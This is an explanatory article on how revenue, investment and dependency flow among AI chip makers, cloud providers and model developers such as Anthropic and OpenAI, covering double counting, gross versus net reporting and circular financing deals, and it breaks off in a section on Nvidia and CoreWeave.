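# Indirect Revenue and Dependency in the AI Supply Chain

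## The companies in the AI supply chain and the deals between them

The AI supply chain is the network of companies that build AI systems and bring them to users. Some make specialised chips. Others install the chips in data centres and rent out the processing capacity, known as compute. They price it by the hour or, in large contracts, by the gigawatt. Model developers use compute to train and run general-purpose AI models, and other companies put those models into search engines, phones and office software.

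These companies also invest in one another, resell one another's products and promise to pay if a partner cannot. If a cloud company invests in a developer that rents its servers, some of the cloud company's sales may be funded by its own investment. Indirect revenue means sales that depend on spending or funding that first passed through another firm in the chain. Final demand is spending by users outside the chain, and in the long run it has to cover the costs of every firm inside.

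The same deals also create dependence. A developer that rents most of its compute from two or three clouds cannot easily defy any of them, and a supplier that builds data centres for one developer has a strong interest in that developer's survival. Many of the best-documented examples involve Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and disclosed its large contracts before listing on Nasdaq in November 2026. The listing raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

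### From chips to products

Designing a chip and manufacturing it are mostly separate businesses. Nvidia and AMD design graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do much of the world's AI computing. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures chips for such designers on machines from the Dutch company ASML. The largest cloud companies have also begun to design their own chips. Amazon has Trainium, and Google has the tensor processing unit (TPU), which it designs with the chip company Broadcom (Dina, 2026, *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*). AI developers can use several kinds of chip. Anthropic, for example, runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs and GPUs from both Nvidia and AMD, and describes them as a single interchangeable pool.

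Cloud companies give developers access to chips. The biggest, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale are newer and smaller, and mainly rent out AI chips. Demand has also drawn in companies from other industries. Akamai, which built its business on speeding up website delivery, has a contract with Anthropic worth about $11.6 billion over seven years. SpaceX, the rocket company, has agreed to provide Anthropic with computing capacity worth up to $120.5 billion.

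The main model developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the French company Mistral and xAI. SpaceX, which rents machines to Anthropic, also owns its competitor xAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Developers need compute for research and training as well as for serving customers, and research and training can use much more of it. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, puts Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion, with less than a third spent on serving Claude's customers. Developers also buy training data from firms such as Scale AI and Mercor.

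Finished models reach users by several routes. OpenAI and Anthropic sell directly through ChatGPT and Claude. Businesses can also get Claude through the marketplaces of all three hyperscalers, where they already buy storage and software. Other companies build a developer's model into their own branded products. Apple uses Google's Gemini for its assistant Siri, and IBM has put OpenAI's models into the platform its consultants use for clients.

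### One company, several roles

Google operates at all of these stages. On its *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors about its latest TPUs, the Nvidia GPUs it rents out alongside them, its cloud business, Search and YouTube. Google trains the Gemini models. It also owns part of Anthropic, supplies it with compute and sells Claude to Google's cloud customers. When a business picks Claude over Gemini on Google's cloud, Google loses a sale for its own model but collects a fee. It may also earn more from renting compute to Anthropic, and its shares in Anthropic may gain value.

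Google is unusual in its breadth, but the table shows that other large companies overlap in similar ways. The table draws on *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026), which sorts the big technology companies by their ties to Anthropic, and DW's *AI ecosystem's 'circular' investment* (2026), which surveys investments across the industry.

| Company | Chips | Compute | Models | Route to users | Stakes in developers |
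| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet (Google) | TPU | Google Cloud | Gemini | Search, YouTube, Vertex AI marketplace | Anthropic, SpaceX |
| Amazon | Trainium | Amazon Web Services | Own models | Bedrock marketplace | Anthropic |
| Microsoft | Maia | Azure | Own models | Azure marketplace, Copilot | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Nvidia | GPUs | Rents it from CoreWeave and Nebius | Own models, though no close rival to Claude | – | OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, SpaceX |
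| SpaceX | – | Rents it to Anthropic and Google | Grok, through xAI | Grok chatbot | Owns xAI |

These roles can conflict. StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026) summarizes Alphabet's second-quarter earnings call. According to the summary, management gives Google's own frontier AI work first priority for TPUs, then balances internal needs against those of outside customers. Anthropic is one of those customers. Its contract presumably protects the capacity it has already bought, so the ranking matters more for any additional capacity it wants to buy.

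### The kinds of deal

Seven kinds of deal account for most of the ties in this industry.

| Deal | What the parties agree | Which way money moves | Which way dependence runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equity investment | An investor buys shares, or notes that can later turn into shares. | Investor to company | The company relies on the investor for capital. The investor's results come to rest on the company's value. |
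| Compute purchase | A developer buys or leases capacity, often years ahead. | Developer to supplier | The developer relies on the supplier for capacity. A small supplier may rely as heavily on the developer for sales. |
| Cloud credit | A cloud company grants an allowance of compute that works only on its own machines. | No cash moves when the developer uses it | The developer relies on the cloud that issued the credit. |
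| Revenue share | One firm hands over a fraction of certain sales. | Seller to the holder of the right | The holder relies on the seller's success. |
| Distribution agreement | A platform offers a developer's product to the platform's customers. | Customer to developer, less the platform's fee | The developer relies on the platform for access to customers. |
| Model licence | A developer lets another firm run its model or build it into a product. | Product maker to developer | The product maker relies on the developer's model. |
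| Guarantee | A firm promises to pay, or to cover a loss in value, if another firm cannot. | None unless the promise falls due, then guarantor to lender or landlord | The borrower relies on the guarantor's credit. The guarantor is exposed to the borrower's failure. |

Who pays whom is a poor guide to who depends on whom. A developer depends on both its cloud supplier, which it pays, and its investors, which pay it.

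The two parties to a contract can also depend on each other, and the balance between them varies with their size. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) divides the yearly value of each of Anthropic's supply contracts by the supplier's yearly revenue. The Akamai contract is worth about $1.66 billion a year, or 39% of Akamai's revenue. The Google contract is about ten times as large, at $16.5 billion a year, but equals only about 4% of Alphabet's revenue. Losing Anthropic would therefore hurt Akamai far more than it would hurt Google's cloud business. The ratio covers only supply contracts, so it leaves out what a supplier might lose as a shareholder.

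Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by the end of June 2026, with $8 billion in convertible notes, which can turn into shares, and $10 billion in preferred stock, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Gains on Alphabet's investments, chiefly Anthropic and SpaceX, made up most of its reported profit in the second quarter of 2026, supplying $6.26 of its $9.11 in earnings per share (Fortune, 2026). Most of that gain reflects higher valuations, which can fall.

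Companies often buy compute through a compute commitment, a contract to spend a stated amount over several years. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110.0 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft. It owes these minimums whether or not it uses the capacity, but it pays only as the providers deliver it (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Guarantees are harder to confirm than these signed contracts, because the largest one under discussion surfaced in a press report and is not binding until the parties sign. In August 2026, DW described talks, first reported by *The Wall Street Journal*, in which Nvidia would guarantee almost $250 billion for an OpenAI data-centre project.

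Companies usually bundle several of these deals together. In January 2025, staff at the FTC, the US competition and consumer-protection agency, reported on the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. They found equity stakes, revenue-sharing rights, discounted compute and multi-billion-dollar spending commitments within the same partnerships. The developers had agreed to spend a set amount of the investment money on the investor's cloud. That portion of the cash works much like a cloud credit, even though the accounts record an investment and then a sale.

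Cloud providers also distribute Anthropic's models in return for a share of the revenue. Their marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic signs its own contracts with these customers and pays the cloud provider a fee. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026) cites a Reuters calculation, based on the draft prospectus, that this fee was about 16 cents of every dollar sold through Amazon and Google in 2025. Amazon and Google also collect the payments. At the end of 2025, 60% of the money customers owed Anthropic was due to arrive through them.

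### Why the chain is a network with loops

People in the industry call chip makers "upstream" and app makers "downstream". In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), who built a public dataset of ties between AI organisations, define the terms more precisely. One organisation is upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work. The organisations it supplies in this way, directly or through others, are downstream of it. In one of the paper's examples, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, gets OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud. ByteDance is thus two steps downstream of OpenAI, and a change in OpenAI's models or terms could reach it through Microsoft.

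The labels work as long as no path of arrows returns to its starting point, because only then can the companies be lined up so that every arrow points from an earlier company to a later one. Nvidia and CoreWeave cannot be lined up this way. Nvidia supplies the chips that CoreWeave rents out, which puts Nvidia first, but it also rents computing capacity from CoreWeave, which puts CoreWeave first. Nvidia owns shares in CoreWeave as well, so it is supplier, customer and investor to the same company.

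Longer loops are easy to miss because each company may deal only with its neighbours. For example, SpaceX rents compute to Anthropic, Anthropic supplies Claude to Google's cloud marketplace, and Google's parent, Alphabet, owns shares in SpaceX. The companies do not depend equally on these links. SpaceX raised $75 billion from the public in June 2026 and can hardly need Alphabet's money to keep running, whereas Anthropic would struggle to replace its compute at short notice.

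One solution is to follow a single asset at a time, which Cen and colleagues call taking a slice of the network. In the compute slice, Google is upstream of Anthropic, while in the model slice, Anthropic is upstream of the businesses that use Claude on Google's cloud. Each label is correct within its slice. But slicing hides any influence that crosses from one asset to another, such as when a cloud company uses its control of scarce chips to win better terms for selling a developer's models.

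Two firms may buy from each other simply because each does something well, and a loop of this kind is not a warning sign. Other loops amount to circular financing, in which a supplier funds a customer that then buys from it. A diagram of arrows does not show which kind a loop is, because that depends on the contract terms and on whether users outside the loop are paying.

### Conduct and losses

Judging power and risk in this network depends partly on knowing which companies could change another's conduct. Anthropic's large partners have little control over it through votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by its founders has 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and an independent trust chooses most of the board. Its strategic business partners mainly hold a class of stock with almost no voting rights, and separate caps limit Amazon to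 12% and Google to 14.99%. But Amazon and Google supply much of Anthropic's compute and bring in nearly half its sales, so any leverage either has over Anthropic probably comes from those contracts.

The other question is who would bear the loss if one firm failed. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic must pay for its compute for years, while its customers can leave at any time. If enough of them left, the losses would spread to the companies that have contracts with Anthropic and to those that hold stakes in it. At the end of September 2026, Amazon valued its Anthropic securities at $238.7 billion, more than twice the minimum that Anthropic has promised to spend with it. Akamai, by contrast, would mainly lose sales. A company with great influence over Anthropic might lose little if Anthropic failed, and one with no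 influence might lose a great deal, so who could change a firm's conduct and who would pay for its failure are separate questions.

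## How one customer's payment becomes several companies' revenue

When a customer pays for an AI model, several companies usually record revenue from the same payment. The developer spends part of it on compute from a cloud company, which spends part of that on chips. Their combined revenue can far exceed what the customer paid, even if each company's accounts are correct.

Counting the same payment as revenue at several companies and adding up the total is what economists call double counting. Avoiding it means separating final demand, the money that users outside the chain spend, from the indirect revenue that appears as companies pass that money on. Value added is a company's sales minus its purchases from other companies. Profit is smaller than value added, which also has to cover wages, interest, taxes and wear on equipment.

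### A $100 sale

In an invented example, a customer pays $100 to use a model through a cloud marketplace. The cloud company keeps $20 as its fee and passes $80 to the developer. The developer spends $50 renting compute from the same cloud company, which spends $30 on chips. For simplicity, the chips count as a current cost and the chip maker buys nothing from anyone else.

The total of reported sales depends on whether the developer or the cloud company counts the customer's full $100 as revenue.

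| Company | Sales if the developer counts the full price | Sales if the cloud counts the full price | Value added in both cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | $100 | $80 | $30 |
| Cloud company | $70 ($20 fee, $50 compute) | $150 ($100 model, $50 compute) | $40 |
| Chip maker | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| Total | $200 | $260 | $100 |

A developer that counts the full price as revenue treats the $20 fee as something it buys from the cloud company. A cloud company that counts the full price treats the model as something it buys for $80 and resells for $100. The payments and each company's value added are the same either way, and the companies' combined value added equals the $100 the customer spent. Indirect revenue, the difference between reported sales and final demand, is $100 if the developer counts the full price and $160 if the cloud company does. Using the companies' total sales to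 measure customers' spending would overstate it by that amount.

More companies in the chain mean more double counting. If the chip maker paid $10 to a manufacturer such as TSMC, total reported sales would rise by $10, but value added would still total $100. A company can also add value and still lose money. A developer with $30 of value added and $40 of wages loses $10 on the sale, even if all its suppliers are profitable.

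Indirect revenue can also start with an investor. If an investor gives the developer $25 and the developer spends it on more compute, the cloud company's sales rise by $25, but final demand does not change.

### Following payments through a network

Real supply chains have many companies and many loops, so economists trace them with the input-output model, which Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. Its central equation is

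x = (I − A)⁻¹f

Here x lists every company's total sales, and f lists each company's sales to final users. A is a table with one row and one column for each company. The entry in row i and column j is the amount company j spends on company i's products for each dollar of its own sales. Multiplying A by x gives each company's sales to the others. Adding sales to final users gives total sales, so x = Ax + f. Solving for x gives the equation above, where I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1.

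The inverse is shorthand for the sum f + Af + A²f + A³f, and so on. The term f is the original sale, Af is what the seller buys to supply it, and A²f is what those suppliers buy in turn. When the developer in the example counts the full price, the first three terms are $100, $70 and $30, and the rest are zero.

When the cloud company counts the full price, the payments form a loop, because the cloud company buys the model from the developer and the developer rents compute from the cloud company. The cloud company spends $80 of its $150 in sales on the model, or about 53 cents per dollar, and the developer spends 62.5 cents of each dollar of its own sales on the cloud company's compute. Each dollar of cloud sales therefore leads to about 33 cents of further cloud sales. Starting from $100, the total is $100 + $33.33 + $11.11 + ..., which converges to $150. The equation also explains why value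 added is the same in both cases. Since x − Ax = f, total sales minus total purchases between companies must equal final demand, however the companies divide up the sales.

The AI industry fits this model imperfectly, partly because chips last for years. A chip maker books its sale at once, while the buyer spreads the cost over several years. During a building boom, chip sales can therefore far exceed what current spending by AI users could support. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026) reports that the company's servers, network equipment and software had cost $215.9 billion by the end of June 2026, $83 billion more than a year earlier. Depreciation, the portion of past purchases that a company charges as a cost for the year, was $34.3 billion on all its property and equipment.

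The other difficulty is that A is accurate only if purchases rise and fall with sales. But developers buy much of their compute for research, often under contracts with fixed minimums, and investors may pay for some of it. If a developer spends $1.50 on compute for each dollar it earns, the equation will attribute all $1.50 to its customers. An analyst would need to list the investor-funded part separately.

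Filling in A is harder than solving the equation. Twenty companies would need 380 entries, one for each pairing of a buyer with a different seller. Company accounts mostly give totals, and many different sets of entries would fit the same totals. The contracts that would determine the right entries are largely confidential. US companies must report when a single customer supplies at least 10% of revenue, but they don't have to name the customer. For a company of Microsoft's size, that threshold is about $33 billion a year.

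Researchers can recover some entries from the other party's documents. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, pieced together several of Anthropic's contracts this way. SpaceX, for example, recorded an agreement worth $1.25 billion a month in its prospectus. But CoreWeave used a press release to announce a multi-year deal with Anthropic, reported at $6.8 billion, and has not mentioned it in any of its filings with the US securities regulator.

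Even when a company's customer is known, the revenue entry shows only the immediate payer. In Where's Your Ed At's *Premium*, the technology critic Ed Zitron attributes 67% of CoreWeave's revenue to Microsoft paying for compute that OpenAI uses for training. Those sales depend on OpenAI, although Microsoft is the customer. If OpenAI pays Microsoft for that compute, both Microsoft and CoreWeave earn revenue from the same use of the same chips.

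### Principal or agent

Accounting rules determine which companies may count the customer's full price as revenue. Under US standards, a company is the principal in a sale if it controls the service before the customer receives it. It then reports gross, recording the full price as revenue and the partner's cut as an expense. A company that only arranges for someone else to provide the service is an agent and reports net, recording only its own share as revenue. Signs of control include responsibility for delivering the service, freedom to set the price and, for physical goods, the risk of being left with unsold stock.

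These signs leave room for judgement. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their customer contracts and the case they make to the regulator (*Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, 2026).

Anthropic considers itself the principal when it sells Claude through cloud marketplaces because it sets the price and delivers the service. These sales through Amazon and Google came to about $2.16 billion in 2025. According to 龙, Anthropic paid the two companies about $351 million in fees, which it recorded under sales and marketing costs. Subtracting those fees from revenue instead would have lowered its 2025 total of almost $4.6 billion by about 8%. That is within the 6% to 10% range that a person familiar with Anthropic's finances estimated to Axios in 2026.

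The choice leaves operating profit unchanged, but it can make a business look more or less efficient. In the $100 example, a developer that reports gross and records the $20 marketplace fee as a marketing cost has $50 left after paying for compute, a gross margin of 50%. A developer that reports net has $80 in revenue and $30 left after paying for compute, a gross margin of 37.5%. Once the first developer pays the marketplace fee, both have $30.

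OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. It reportedly told investors and employees that Anthropic's method inflated Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars, as 龙 notes. A few months later, in late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. That figure was calculated by much the same method as Anthropic's. In October, Mills (2026) explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the actual figure was about $50 billion. OpenAI had supplied the higher figure to investors who wanted a direct comparison with Anthropic.

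A second $70 billion figure adds to the confusion. *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI expected its annualised revenue to reach $70 billion by the end of the year. That figure was a forecast of growth, whereas the September one came from a change of method. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) covered the slowdown in early December. According to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), annualised revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, 20% below what OpenAI had hoped for. Reaching $70 billion by the new year would take 40% growth in a month.

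Annualised revenue is a projection. OpenAI calculates it by adding income from active subscriptions to a yearly estimate of customers' usage, based on recent data. For a fast-growing company, the projection can be much higher than recognised revenue implies. Sacra, which publishes research on private companies, lists Anthropic's recognised revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.96 billion, equivalent to about $68 billion a year, and its annualised rate as $80 billion.

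Gross reporting raises OpenAI's annualised revenue by $20 billion, or 40%, a far larger change than it makes to Anthropic's. If partners keep that $20 billion, their share would be 29 cents of every dollar if they handled all of OpenAI's sales. Because OpenAI also sells ChatGPT directly, their share of the sales they do handle would be higher still, and well above the 16 cents that Amazon and Google took on Claude. The terms of OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft probably account for much of the difference.

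### The Microsoft–OpenAI revenue share

Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their partnership in April 2026, as Semafor's *OpenAI reportedly misses key internal revenue* (2026) noted. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue, which is 20% according to Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, in Morningstar's *Ahead of IPOs, AI giants keep making circular deals*. The new terms cap the total, and the payments were reported to run through 2030. Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, but it no longer pays OpenAI a share of those sales, as Zitron points out in *The AI Demand Bubble*.

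A $100 ChatGPT subscription therefore produces revenue for Microsoft even though no marketplace is involved. OpenAI records $100, and Microsoft records $20 plus whatever OpenAI spends on Azure to serve the customer. But Microsoft owes OpenAI nothing when it sells $100 of access to an OpenAI model on Azure. Under net reporting, OpenAI would presumably record no revenue from that sale. Gross reporting would add the full $100 to OpenAI's revenue, which would help explain the $20 billion gap.

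If the 20% rate applied to all of OpenAI's current annualised revenue, Microsoft would receive about $10 billion a year until the payments reached the cap. OpenAI owes the money whether or not it makes a profit, and by Landymore's account it had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Rolfes argues in the Morningstar article that when OpenAI's revenue disappoints, Microsoft gets paid first and does not share the pain. This is right about the order of payment but understates Microsoft's exposure, because the payments it receives fall with OpenAI's sales, and the value of its 27% holding most likely falls too.

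### How much the clouds sell to two developers

Microsoft has published the clearest figure for a hyperscaler's dependence on one developer. In its report for the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, it disclosed for the first time that commercial agreements with OpenAI had brought in $24.1 billion, including Azure services and the revenue share. OpenAI still owed Microsoft $6 billion under these agreements, equal to about three months of this revenue, according to CentrumXP's *Microsoft wyjawia, ile zarobił na partnerstwie z OpenAI*. The revenue share was probably the smaller part. Wells Fargo analysts, quoted by Zitron, put it slightly below the roughly $3.9 billion that Microsoft earned from AI in Microsoft 365.

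Microsoft recorded $6.5 billion in gains on its stake in OpenAI as other income, which raised its profit but not its revenue. Most of this was a one-time gain from OpenAI restructuring its ownership. In the previous year, Microsoft recorded a $4.8 billion loss on the investment.

The table below shows $24.1 billion as a share of Microsoft's total revenue and of its cloud, Azure and AI revenue. The company, cloud and Azure totals come from Microsoft's fourth-quarter earnings call (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft did not publish its AI revenue for the year, so the last row uses Wells Fargo's estimate.

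| Compared with | Total | OpenAI's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All Microsoft revenue | $331 billion | 7% |
| Microsoft Cloud, which includes office software and part of LinkedIn | $214 billion | 11% |
| Azure | $100 billion | 24% at most |
| Microsoft's AI sales (Wells Fargo estimate) | $34.5 billion | 70% |

Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told investors that 90% of cloud spending came from outside the two main AI developers, while Newsquawk's *Microsoft (MSFT) says AI sales mostly come from OpenAI, according to disclosures* puts OpenAI at about 70% of AI sales. Both can be right because Hood's total includes a great deal of ordinary business software, while the AI total leaves out most of what Microsoft sells.

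Zitron makes a broader claim, that analysts attribute more than 70% of AI revenue at Amazon, Microsoft and Google to OpenAI and Anthropic. An earlier version, in Where's Your Ed At's *Premium*, was his own estimate that OpenAI's $24 billion of annualised spending made up 70% or more of Microsoft's $37 billion AI run rate, although those figures give 65%. *The AI Demand Bubble* relies on bank analysts' notes instead, and quotes enough of their figures for readers to check the calculation.

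| Cloud company and period | Source of the figures | From OpenAI and Anthropic | All AI revenue | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon, 2026 | Barclays | $23.1 billion | $31.6 billion | 73% |
| Amazon, 2026 | UBS | $18.3 billion | $30.9 billion | 59% |
| Microsoft, fiscal 2026 | Microsoft for OpenAI alone, Wells Fargo for the total | $24.1 billion | $34.5 billion | 70% |
| Google, 2026 | UBS, adding developers' compute to sales on the Vertex AI platform | $35.6 billion | $63.9 billion | 56% |

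The claim holds for Microsoft. Wells Fargo's own estimate, which includes Anthropic, is 70% or more. For Amazon, whether the claim holds depends on which bank's estimate is used. Zitron found the UBS note just before publishing and kept using the Barclays figures for the rest of his argument.

Zitron's case is weakest for Google, because no analyst he quotes gives a figure above 70%. UBS estimated that the two developers would supply 28% of all Google Cloud revenue in 2026 and 49% in 2027, and PPC Land (2026) reports nearly the same numbers. Zitron inferred from UBS's estimates that the developers must supply at least 75% of Google's AI revenue. UBS's components give 56%, or 61% with a lower figure for Vertex that Zitron uses elsewhere. If UBS left out any other AI revenue, the share would be lower. Combining the three companies gives a range of roughly 60% to 67%, though their financial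 years do not match and every figure except Microsoft's for OpenAI is an estimate.

Zitron would also count sales of Claude on the clouds' own platforms, since those sales depend on Anthropic too. Counting them is a fair way to estimate what Google would lose if Anthropic disappeared, although some customers would switch to Gemini. But they probably add less than he supposes, because Google should record only its fee on each Claude sale if Anthropic is the principal. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) takes that total, for the first half of 2026, from the prospectus. Marketplaces brought in 48% of it. With a 16% fee, all three hyperscalers together would have earned about $1.25 billion from those sales in the half-year. Google alone would need about $9 billion of Claude-related revenue in 2026 to reach 70%. Claude sales grew quickly after June, but the fees would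 have to grow many times over to reach that amount.

Such concentration does not mean that there is little real demand for AI, although Zitron argues that it does. In the $100 example, one developer accounts for all of the cloud company's compute sales, but an outside customer pays the full amount. A few developers may buy most of the compute because millions of people and businesses use AI through them. A better test of demand is whether a developer's customers cover its compute bill. Anthropic's did in the first half of 2026, when its revenue was almost twice the $8.9 billion it spent on compute, though it also had other costs. OpenAI's losses are so large that investors probably pay for a good part of its compute.

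Concentration still matters for the cloud companies. UBS estimates that Anthropic's share of Google Cloud revenue will rise from 21% in 2026 to 44% in 2027. Where's Your Ed At's *Don't Look Up* reports that UBS expects all AI sales to make up 26% of Amazon's cloud revenue in 2026. If OpenAI and Anthropic account for 59% to 73% of those AI sales, as estimated, they would provide about 15% to 19% of Amazon's cloud revenue. Losing either customer would hurt Amazon, but most of its cloud business would remain.

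### Sales that have not happened yet

Backlog, the contracted sales that a company has yet to deliver, can be more concentrated than current revenue. Microsoft (2026) reported a commercial backlog of $627 billion at the end of March 2026, up 99% in a year. OpenAI has promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, which would make up about 40% of the backlog if Microsoft had delivered none of those services yet. Anthropic's pledge to spend $30 billion on Azure would bring the two developers' share to about 45%. By comparison, OpenAI accounted for 7% of Microsoft's revenue in fiscal 2026.

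Smaller suppliers can depend almost completely on one customer. SB Energy, which the Japanese investor SoftBank controls, filed to go public in 2026 with a backlog of $439 billion. Zitron (2026), in *Premium*, found in the company's prospectus that 99.4% of the data-centre capacity it had under construction was for OpenAI, which is also a shareholder. SB Energy had revenue of $138 million in the first half of the year, nearly all from selling electricity. It expects to receive only $13 billion of the backlog within four years, and $357 billion, or 81%, after more than eight years. It must first spend about $178 billion on construction, and OpenAI must still be able to pay when the data centres are ready.

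Adding companies' backlogs together can count the same spending twice, just as adding their sales can. If OpenAI signs a contract for Azure capacity and Microsoft signs another with CoreWeave to provide some of it, the first contract can enter Microsoft's backlog and the second CoreWeave's. Adding the two would count that part of OpenAI's future spending twice. If OpenAI later cut that spending, the loss would fall first on whichever company could not get out of its contract.

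## When suppliers fund their own customers

In circular financing, a supplier funds or backs its own customer. The supplier may buy shares in the customer, give the customer shares in itself, or promise to rent back part of what the customer builds. The customer then places orders with the supplier, or with a cloud company that buys from the supplier. The revenue is genuine, because the goods are delivered and used. But some of the money behind the order came from the supplier, so the order is weaker evidence that anyone else is willing to pay.

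The US Federal Reserve described the practice in its Financial Stability Report of November 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, notes that the report had a section on borrowing for data centres, which the previous five editions lacked. 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告*, summarises the relevant passage. Chip makers often promise that the GPUs securing a loan will keep a minimum value, which helps AI companies borrow to buy them. The chip makers and hyperscalers backing such loans often also own shares in the borrower. The Fed calls this combination circular financing and concludes that the large companies could lose far more in a downturn than their balance sheets suggest. Others also use the term for deals without a loan, such as share purchases.

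### Vendor credit and round-tripping

Vendor credit is older and simpler than buying shares in a customer. The seller delivers goods now and lets the buyer pay later, or lends the buyer the purchase price. Makers of cars and farm machinery run lending businesses this way. The buyer owes fixed sums on fixed dates, and the seller can estimate beforehand how likely the buyer is to repay. A supplier that buys shares in its customer is not owed repayment, and its return depends on what the customer turns out to be worth.

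Round-tripping is a sham in which money leaves a company and comes back as revenue, through transactions that leave both sides roughly where they began. These transactions lack economic substance, because neither side would make them if they did not make the accounts look better. Around 2000, the US telecoms company Qwest swapped network capacity with other carriers and booked its sales in these swaps as immediate revenue, although the carriers often had little use for what they received. In 2004, Qwest paid $250 million to settle the US securities regulator's fraud charges over these and other sales.

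The large AI deals mostly pass that test. OpenAI needs chips whether or not Nvidia owns shares in it, and it uses them to train models and serve paying customers. A deal would come closer to round-tripping if a supplier rented back capacity it didn't need, or if a customer ordered chips only because the supplier was paying. Outsiders would struggle to detect either, since both depend on what the companies would have done without the deal.

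### Nvidia and OpenAI

The best-known case began with a letter of intent in September 2025. Nvidia announced a partnership to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of its systems for OpenAI. Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as each gigawatt came into use. The money was to move in three steps:

1. Nvidia pays OpenAI for shares.
2. OpenAI uses the cash to help pay for data centres, often by renting them from a cloud company.
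3. The cloud company, or OpenAI itself, buys Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia records the sale.

Nvidia ends up with shares in OpenAI in place of cash, and most of that cash may have returned as revenue from chips. At Nvidia's current gross margin of about 75%, $10 of chips costs around $2.50 to produce. In effect, Nvidia can acquire the shares at a steep discount if OpenAI would not otherwise have bought the chips, but pays full price if it would have.

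The letter of intent was not binding, and Nvidia warned its investors that the two companies might never sign a final agreement. They did not carry out the plan in its original form. Instead, Nvidia agreed in February 2026 to invest $30 billion in an OpenAI funding round, alongside $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from SoftBank. The following month Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company would probably not invest the full $100 billion.

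The new terms cut the amount by 70% and tied it less closely to chip orders. Under the letter of intent, OpenAI would have received about $10 billion for each gigawatt it deployed, much like a rebate. The $30 billion bought ordinary shares in a round with other large investors, and OpenAI could spend the money on anything, including salaries and chips designed by Google or AMD.

Construction costs allow a rough estimate of how large the rebate would have been. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, of which roughly two-thirds, or about $27 billion, is for computing equipment. If Nvidia had supplied all of that equipment, its investment would have equalled 37% of the sales. When OpenAI announced the 2026 round, it said it would use five gigawatts of Nvidia's newest systems. By the same estimate, those systems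 would cost about $137 billion, and Nvidia's $30 billion investment would equal 22% of that.

### AMD's warrants

In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy six gigawatts of chips over several years from AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs. In return, AMD gave OpenAI warrants, which let it buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each.

OpenAI earns these rights in stages. It gets the first batch when it deploys its first gigawatt, which the companies scheduled for the second half of 2026. The rest depend on further purchases and on AMD's share price reaching a series of targets, the last of which is $600. OpenAI can hold the shares, sell them or borrow against them to pay for more chips.

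At the price of about $165 just before the announcement, 160 million AMD shares would be worth $26 billion, or about 16% of the $164 billion that Van Nieuwerburgh estimates six gigawatts of equipment would cost. At $600, they would be worth $96 billion, or 59%. AMD spends no cash in either case. Its other shareholders bear the cost because they end up owning a smaller fraction of the company, though at $600 their shares would be worth more than three times as much as before.

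US accounting rules treat shares given to a customer as a price cut. The supplier estimates the shares' value when it grants them and subtracts that amount from revenue as the customer buys. AMD's reported sales should therefore reflect much of the discount. Nvidia bought OpenAI's shares in a round with other investors. It records the full price of its chips as revenue and the shares as an asset, so its reported sales don't reflect its arrangement the way AMD's do.

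### Nvidia and CoreWeave

The circular flow of money between Nvidia and CoreWeave, a neocloud, also includes rent. Nvidia invested $100 million in CoreWeave in 2023, bought $250 million more in shares when CoreWeave listed in March 2025, and invested another $2 billion in January 2026.

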